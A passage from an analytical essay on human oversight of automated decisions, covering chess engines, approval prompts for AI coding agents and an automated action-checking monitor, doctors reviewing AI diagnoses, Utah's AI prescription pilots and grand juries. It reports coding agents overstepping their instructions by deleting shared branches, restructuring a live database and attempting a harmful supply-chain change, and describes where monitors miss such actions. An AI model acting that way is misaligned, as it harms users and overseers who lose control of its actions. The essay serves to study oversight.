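Other attempts to deal with draws aim to give the players more to do. In the ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), Marjan Šemrl, a former correspondence world champion, describes the usual routine. A player copies the position into a program, turns on the engine, walks the dog for a few hours and then enters the recommended move, which would be rubber-stamping even if the move were excellent.

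Šemrl proposed a tie-break based on predicting the opponent's replies. Between moves 11 and 40, players must submit at least one predicted reply with each move, together with their own answer to it. Each correct prediction earns a point. If the game is drawn, the player with more points wins the tie-break, and Black wins it if the points are equal. In a trial tournament, every game finished so far had been drawn, but the points still separated the players. The ICCF has since made the system available for individual tournaments. In ICCF-sponsored events that use it, a player can win a title without winning more games than they lose.

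But predictions don't measure how much a player improves on an engine. An opponent who always copies a familiar engine should be easy to predict, and another engine can do much of the predicting. The ICCF hopes players will look for moves outside the computer's suggestions to surprise each other. That could raise the override rate without improving the moves.

Nickel describes another experiment, which began in November 2025 with 13 players and 78 games. In its tie-break, a draw usually gives three points to the player with more material at the end and one to the opponent, or two points each if material is level. This rewards advantages too small to win the game, but an engine can pursue those too.

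These reforms leave the choice of moves with the players because the competition exists for them. The ICCF gives them ratings, titles and medals, and its motto means "we are friends". Šemrl says the prediction system has made him carry his games in his head again, and he hardly dares to look when a reply arrives. A court might reasonably remove its judges from bail decisions if they added nothing to a risk score, but a chess federation would defeat its purpose by removing players from the choice of moves.

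The players' formal authority therefore depends on enough people wanting to play, not on their being better than the engine. Entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. Interest is less certain at the top, where the 34th final began with 15 players because the ICCF couldn't find 17 who were both qualified and willing. It has postponed the 35th final until 2027 in the hope of finding enough.

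## People who approve the actions of AI coding agents

A correspondence chess player can spend days on one engine suggestion, while people who program with AI agents may have to judge dozens or hundreds of commands a day. They approve nearly all of them. In the earlier seeded test, people using Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, stopped few of the dangerous commands. Anthropic made an automated check the default in August 2026.

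### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that carries out software tasks on someone's computer. When a user asks it to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It does much of this by issuing commands, the typed instructions that programmers use. Commands can also delete files, install software or send data over the internet.

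Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It shows the user the action in a permission prompt and goes ahead only if the user approves. This makes the user a reviewer who can veto each action the agent proposes.

The veto matters because agents sometimes do more than anyone asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes several internal cases. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning the agent took initiative in a way the user didn't intend.

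Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the March article and 97% according to Anthropic's August report. As with the Utah warrants, neither figure shows how closely users read the prompts.

### A test with 1,053 dangerous commands

For the seeded test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

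Anthropic also ran the commands through *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The published totals break down as follows.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
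| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding the human veto to the check raises detection by only about half a percentage point.

Some of the six extra catches may have been luck. Users ordinarily refuse 3% of prompts, and someone who refused that share at random would have stopped three or four of the 116 commands that the check missed. The testers stopped only 5% of those commands, compared with 15% of the ones the check caught. People and software tended to miss the same commands, so each is a poor backup for the other.

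Whether the extra catches are worth the time depends on how much harm a missed command could do. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. On the study's figures, people who reviewed a million commands would catch about six that the check had let through, or one for every 175,000 prompts. At five seconds a prompt, each catch would take about 240 hours of review. That is too much for a hobby project but could be reasonable for a system whose failure would cost millions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

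The testers in the study were not working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than people with their own code to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and reports that auto mode users in business accounts complete about 25% more code changes. A modest bias could hardly explain a gap of 800 to 6, but the artificial setting could account for some of it.

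A more important limit is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so spotting them took no special knowledge of what the user wanted. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A seeded test built from such cases would give human reviewers a fairer chance, because the user knows what they agreed to and the software has to infer it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that automated checks miss some oversteps when the user's request is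 deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the seeded test, because users chose their own mode. In March Anthropic had warned against relying on auto mode for high-stakes systems, so people who kept approving by hand may have been doing riskier work.

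### Fatigue accounts for only part of the problem

Programmers call it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention after approving many prompts. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check blocked the same share however long the session lasted. Some of the drop could reflect differences between testers, if those who got through 50 prompts were also the quickest to click through them.

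Detection falls steeply during a session, but even near the start testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Shorter sessions might therefore bring detection back to 17%, but probably not much higher. The testers may have learned to click through prompts long before the study, and people generally tend to overlook rare faults, which would have affected the testers from the start.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how fatigue could make additional review harmful. Software gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far, reliability is

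*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With *C* set to 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when checking the dangerous ones.

This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted that curve to real people. Anthropic's testers started at 17% reliability rather than 100%, so they had much less to lose, and sparing their attention would help less than the simulation suggests.

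### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes code. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. General trust in the agent can't easily explain the difference, because both figures are for the same product.

Part of the gap between refusal rates for plans and for permission prompts arises because one plan may cover a task that later produces dozens of prompts. If a user refused each prompt independently with a probability of 3%, a task with 16 prompts would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. Real refusals probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the gap must still be smaller per task than per decision.

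Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't edited anything yet, whereas refusing a command interrupts a task already under way. Rejecting a plan often amounts to asking for a revision. The user can choose to keep planning and tell Claude what to change, much as an ethics board sends back a consent form.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares designs for approval and concludes that plans and previews of file edits give users the most information. Most prompts in real products instead show a raw command on a single line, which gives users much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the user had approved a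 prompt that didn't make the effect clear. For instance, a command to run a script doesn't show what the script will do.

Finally, programmers can judge a plan using their knowledge of what the project is for, even though they may not know every effect of a command. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. Sixty-five percent said they did so when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

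The contrast suggests that a user's judgement is more useful before the work starts, though the 39% figure doesn't show that people review plans well. Showing that would take a test with deliberately faulty plans. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) also suggests that early input helps. It tested the automated checks in three coding agents, using tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files, and found that they work better when given an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. Spending a minute writing down what the agent may delete could therefore do more good than approving a hundred commands.

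### How the veto became optional

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an opt-in research preview. Anthropic offered it first to customers on the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 7 the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. On October 22 it said it would make the same change the following week in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to the current documentation, auto mode is now the default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, with some exceptions. For example, sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

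Many users had given up the veto before Anthropic changed the default. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users had at least once bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading this behaviour as consent, since people may keep clicking "allow" out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with their work. Anthropic's argument for the new default partly avoids this problem because it also rests on the seeded test, which measured whether the clicking protected anyone.

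The user keeps the formal power to refuse. Users can press two keys to return to Manual mode, and they can list commands that must always wait for approval. An employer can turn auto mode off for everyone. Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the check will treat it as a reason to block. Anthropic cautions that the check can lose such a limit when the software shortens a long conversation, so a guarantee requires a formal rule.

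Without these steps, the check makes most of the refusals, and a user who used to refuse actions now mostly decides whether to allow those the check has blocked. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves a prompted action. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and allow Claude to retry one.

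This should make dangerous commands a much larger share of those that people see. In March the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that the check catches 89% of those. Out of 100,000 commands, it would block 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly 18% of the blocked commands would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all commands. But most would still be false alarms, and users might learn to approve them without scrutiny too. The user may also have been away for an hour and have to work out what the agent has been doing, rather like Bainbridge's plant operator who arrives in the middle of an emergency.

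### Who reads the finished code

Permission prompts cover what an agent does while it works. Programmers also review the code it produces, usually as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reads before it is added to the shared code. These reviewers can take their time, but they have a growing amount of code to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer with AI, and the developers reached it in the tenth month. Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer's load doubled.

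The company had reached the point, described earlier, where people don't have time to read everything submitted. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages don't show how much work the reviewers were still doing. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to roughly 65, while the number that received no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load mainly by approving others without comment.

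The loss of human review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals and quick fixes would not reveal code that is gradually becoming harder to maintain. People also still paid attention to AI-written changes when they reviewed them. These changes received about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

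Other organisations may not have followed the same path, because this company had an explicit target and put no limit on its developers' use of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations and found that, throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people.

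Careful reading of code doesn't seem to carry over to permission prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, too small a difference to be reliable. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more casually. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still,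 warning people about the risks is unlikely to prevent careless approval if those who already know about them are no more careful.

Human review of code can still stop serious harm, as it did in 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, a project's maintainer refused a harmful change from an AI agent that the institute was testing. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the refusal followed a student's warning.

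### Whether agents make their reviewers worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents damages the abilities users need to supervise them. A user has to pursue a goal and judge the agent's steps at the same time, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. Most decisions are routine, so people approve them by habit and then find it hard to switch to careful thought when something unusual appears. Over time, they also lose skill in the way Bainbridge described.

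The paper also describes a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals of human approval. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, which make the next user even less likely to look further.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's test supports the short-term claim, since detection fell within a single session. For the long-term loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of AI use and on people's accounts of their own experience. The feedback loop is a prediction that depends on AI developers mistaking approvals for good judgement, but Anthropic, at least, has publicly concluded that many approvals are reflexive.

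Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The company that He and colleagues studied did adapt, but mainly by handing review to software. Mitchell and colleagues say better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and users seldom study them closely.

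Remedies for people who approve coding agents' actions include grouping related changes so that a person can judge them together, and asking reviewers to record an opinion before they see the agent's. Employers could plant known errors and have anyone who misses one take a break. They could also have programmers regularly work without AI, and avoid assigning approval to people who benefit when the work is approved. Several of these measures would slow the work, and tracking how well people review could easily become a way of monitoring employees.

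Auto mode fits one item on their list, which is to let software check whatever doesn't require human judgement. But users who rarely see a command will get little practice judging one, and Anthropic still relies on them to review the changes that could do the most damage.

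## Doctors who check an AI's diagnosis or prescription

Doctors usually know far more about what they are reviewing than people who click through permission prompts, and regulators count on that knowledge. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). This should improve decisions if doctors can tell when the AI is wrong. In trials they have often failed to, and some have done worse with an AI's help than the AI did alone.

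### What doctors add to a language model

The best-known result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, as well as their usual reference works. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

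The comparison slightly favored the model, because the researchers wrote its prompts carefully and the doctors had no training in using it. The 16-point gap was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. Even so, the doctors gained very little from having access to a source of better answers.

Later research has overturned part of this result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), from many of the same researchers, tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, though that comparison was too imprecise to rule out that the doctors added several points.

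Models have improved a lot since then. Medical Economics reports that o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. Diagnosing from a written case leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient and deciding which tests to order. But a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis by reading the file is in much the same position as those 20 physicians.

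Doctors can also lose accuracy when the model is wrong. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half of them saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, which they were free to ignore. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors who saw only correct advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 23 percentage points on average.

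### When the pair does worse than its better half

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while results were more promising for tasks such as writing.

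Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI classifies 90% of X-rays correctly and a doctor 75%, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. On average, they disagree on 30 out of 100 X-rays, and the AI is right on 22.5 of those and the doctor on 7.5. If the doctor makes the final decision, she must choose the right answer in more than 75% of the disagreements to beat the AI alone. If she settled each disagreement with a coin toss, the pair would get 82.5% right on average, which is better than her own 75% but worse than the AI's 90%.

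Doctors may favor AI advice that matches what they already think. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who reject correct advice because it conflicts with their first impression and accept wrong advice because it agrees with what they already believed.

A doctor working with an AI can still help patients a great deal, even if the two together do worse than the AI alone. HealthDay (2026) describes a study of 357 people at risk of heart disease, in which primary care providers used either an ordinary stethoscope or one with AI. They detected 92.3% of significant valve disease with the AI and 46.2% without it. Those percentages could come from as few as 13 people with the disease, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

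Vaccaro and colleagues' averages come from experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most of today's models existed. But the pattern they found gives little reason to expect better models to make human review more useful, since AI now outperforms people at more tasks.

### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

A doctor's review could still be worth having if it protected patients when a normally reliable AI malfunctioned. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 people in Germany. The researchers describe all of them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI.

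The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that it became steadily worse. It made one error in the first ten recordings, four in the next ten and five in the ten after that. In the last ten it was wrong every time. The picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording in those last ten, which gave participants another sign that something had broken.

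Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they must have followed bad advice 42% of the time. Anyone who had realised this could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of each recommendation. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

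In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI worked well and was right 90% of the time. Participants using it were less accurate than that, so human review made the results worse. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, participants did better than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but they did worse than people working without it.

Older software had a similar effect. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

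### Why judging first did not help

A popular remedy, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing*, is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Someone who has already studied the evidence should be better able to recognise a bad recommendation and less likely to start from the AI's answer. Half of the participants in the heart-sound study worked this way. They gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds.

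In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The study is better evidence that judging first doesn't help much, although with 24 people per group it could have missed a small benefit.

The accuracy of participants' recorded first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, even when the sounds and pictures no longer matched. In the last block, participants must therefore have changed many correct answers to agree with a wrong recommendation. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

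By the earlier deference calculation, deferring to the AI would have been sensible if it had still been 96% accurate. The participants seem to have applied a reasonable rule to an outdated accuracy figure.

A reviewer who privately reaches the correct verdict may therefore still approve a wrong proposal out of misplaced trust rather than fear. These participants had no superior to please and nothing obvious to lose by disagreeing. Since trust and fear can leave the same record, an institution would also need to ask reviewers how much they trust the proposer.

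Recording a doctor's first answer could still be useful if someone other than that doctor acted on it. A hospital could send disagreements to a second doctor without revealing which answer came from the AI, and it could also count how often they occur. In the X-ray example, the doctor and the AI disagree on about 30% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, and on about 45% if its accuracy falls to 60%. A single doctor might not notice the change, but a hospital would see it clearly in a few hundred cases. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, are better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

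The experiment was artificial in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants heard isolated sounds and knew almost nothing about the patients, whereas a doctor in a clinic might notice that a recommendation didn't fit the patient. The AI also failed quickly and completely, whereas doctors in practice may be busier and face subtler faults.

### Finding fewer polyps without the software

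Schlicker and colleagues point out that giving an answer first may also keep doctors in practice. Bainbridge's warning that skills decay without use has some support from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. According to Knowable Magazine, an analysis of 43 clinical trials concluded that doctors find more polyps with this help.

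Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI software after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software.

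The observational study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never received the software, so the fall could have other causes, such as a heavier workload. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, which was 74% more than in the earlier one, and hurried doctors may find less.

Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, also below the original 28.4%. The software normally raises detection, so something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered it throughout the later period. But a loss of skill could also have lowered detection both with and without AI, because the software can only mark a polyp if the doctor points the camera at it.

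Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what a polyp looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when it was off. That would still be dangerous, but they might recover more quickly than from a true loss of skill. A better study would give the software to randomly chosen doctors, test everyone on the same recorded examinations before and after, and test them again after a month without the software.

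If the result is right, patients lose little while the software is running. They are at risk when the software fails or misses something, because the doctor who is supposed to notice has become worse at looking.

### Utah's plan to phase out the doctor

Utah is testing a system in which doctors review an AI's work for a while and then mostly stop. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot asks patients about their health and looks up their prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send a renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances.

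Reports differ on how many renewals doctors would check in Utah's pilot. According to Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, then review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. With 20 classes, doctors would check 5,000 prescriptions before the AI acted alone in every class.

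By about August, seven months into the pilot, the AI was not yet acting alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing its work and that the company would check only 10% of cases in a second phase.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations, so the second doctor sided with the AI in about six of every nine objections. Judged by the second doctor's opinion, the first doctor was right to object about one time in three. Both were Doctronic's doctors reviewing Doctronic's work, though the state has since started an independent review.

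The chatbot referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. If tuning eliminated all the overcautious referrals and no others, the AI would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases. As with the cutoff for Kentucky's risk scores, whoever sets the referral threshold has much of the real authority, because the threshold determines which patients a doctor will see once routine review ends.

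The state's doctors had no veto over the pilot itself. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state continued the pilot but set up a joint working group with the board. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated disagreements between its AI and doctors as moderate risk at most. Officials later removed one drug from the list, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board.

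In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI examine photographs of people with acne and choose among eight creams and other skin treatments. This goes beyond renewal, because no doctor has prescribed the medicine before. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) gives Nolla's review schedule, and the Utah Department of Commerce has published one for Legion, a company that renews psychiatric medication.

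| Pilot | Doctor checks before the pharmacy gets it | Doctor checks every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as Healthesystems describes it | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Random samples, according to Fierce Healthcare |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random samples each month |
| Nolla | First 100 prescriptions | Next 400 patients | At least 10% each month |

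### What the trial period can prove

Legion can move on only if doctors agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Requiring a pass mark is better than requiring only a fixed number of reviews, but careless reviewers make the mark easier to reach.

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, or in 12 or 13 of the first 250 cases. A doctor who spots every error will exceed the limit of four disagreements, and the AI will fail. A doctor who spots three errors in ten will disagree about four times, and the AI will probably pass. Review would then end after the trial period because the doctor had missed most of the errors. Planting a few unsafe renewals among the 250 would show how well the doctors catch errors.

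The 98% mark may also be hard to reach honestly. According to Utah's slides, Doctronic's reviewers agree with its AI about as often as they agree with each other. If two careful doctors agree on only nine cases in ten, even an AI as good as a doctor would fall short of 98%. Legion's cases may be more clear-cut, but a very high score would be a reason to check the reviewers as well as to trust the AI.

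Neither pilot is large enough to detect rare disasters. Even if doctors caught every error, reviewing 1,250 cases would give them only about a 12% chance of finding a mistake that happens once in 10,000 renewals.

### An announced end or an empty signature

Utah's approach is attractive because the state says openly that the machine will decide, so patients, doctors and legislators can object before it happens, as the licensing board did. If a doctor instead signs everything the AI produces, in the way that some insurers' doctors reportedly sign denials in bulk, her signature hides that the machine is deciding and leaves her to take the blame for decisions she didn't really make. The consultant Mark Neely makes this point about the heart-sound study in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), writing that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature".

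The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it harms the patient. When no doctor signs, it is unclear who is responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. That insurance may pay an injured patient, but it doesn't determine who is at fault.

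Poor review can also be better than none. Participants in the heart-sound study mostly failed to notice that the AI had broken, but they still rejected 58% of its wrong answers in the last block. Catching errors matters more for heart medication, where a wrong renewal could kill someone, than for acne cream, where a bad prescription may irritate the skin.

Some patients have no doctor available to review the AI's decisions. The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, then have experts audit random samples once it is in use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). An audit can't replace a veto, because it comes too late for the patient concerned. If an AI renews 5,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of the renewals are wrong, a 10% sample will contain about five of the 50 errors.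 A doctor who spots three of them can alert the company, but by then all 50 patients may have taken the medicine.

On balance, a planned end to review is more honest than approval given as a formality, provided the public knows the terms and the trial period tests the reviewers as well as the AI. Utah has met these conditions only in part. The licensing board heard about the pilot late, press accounts disagree about when the doctors' review will end, and the first results came from the company's own staff. The state has at least kept doctors reviewing for longer than the company expected, and it can still order changes if the monthly reports show problems.

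The state may later find it harder to make doctors resume checking every prescription. Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients. If clinics reorganise on that basis, too few doctors could have the time or the practice to do the checks.

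## Grand juries and surveillance judges who hear only the government's side

American grand jurors and the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have much less opportunity to check what the government tells them than a doctor has to check an AI's recommendation, since the doctor can examine the patient. The government chooses the evidence, and usually nobody argues the other side. The reviewers can refuse, but for decades both bodies approved nearly everything. Since the summer of 2025, however, grand juries in several cities have refused charges that federal prosecutors sought.

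### What a grand jury hears

Under the US Constitution, the federal government cannot try someone for a felony, a serious crime, unless a grand jury indicts them (approves the charge) or they waive that protection. Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries* explains that a court summons 16 to 23 local residents, who meet in secret several times a month, sometimes for more than a year. They typically hear only from prosecutors and witnesses, not from the suspect or a defence lawyer. At least 12 must agree to indict.

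The jurors only have to find *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. A conviction requires much stronger proof. As Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) points out, the Justice Department tells prosecutors in its manual not to bring charges unless they will probably have enough evidence to convict. If prosecutors follow the manual, their cases should pass the grand jury easily.

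Grand juries work quickly. In the 2024 fiscal year, they indicted nearly eight people in an average session of about four hours.

### Eleven refusals in a year

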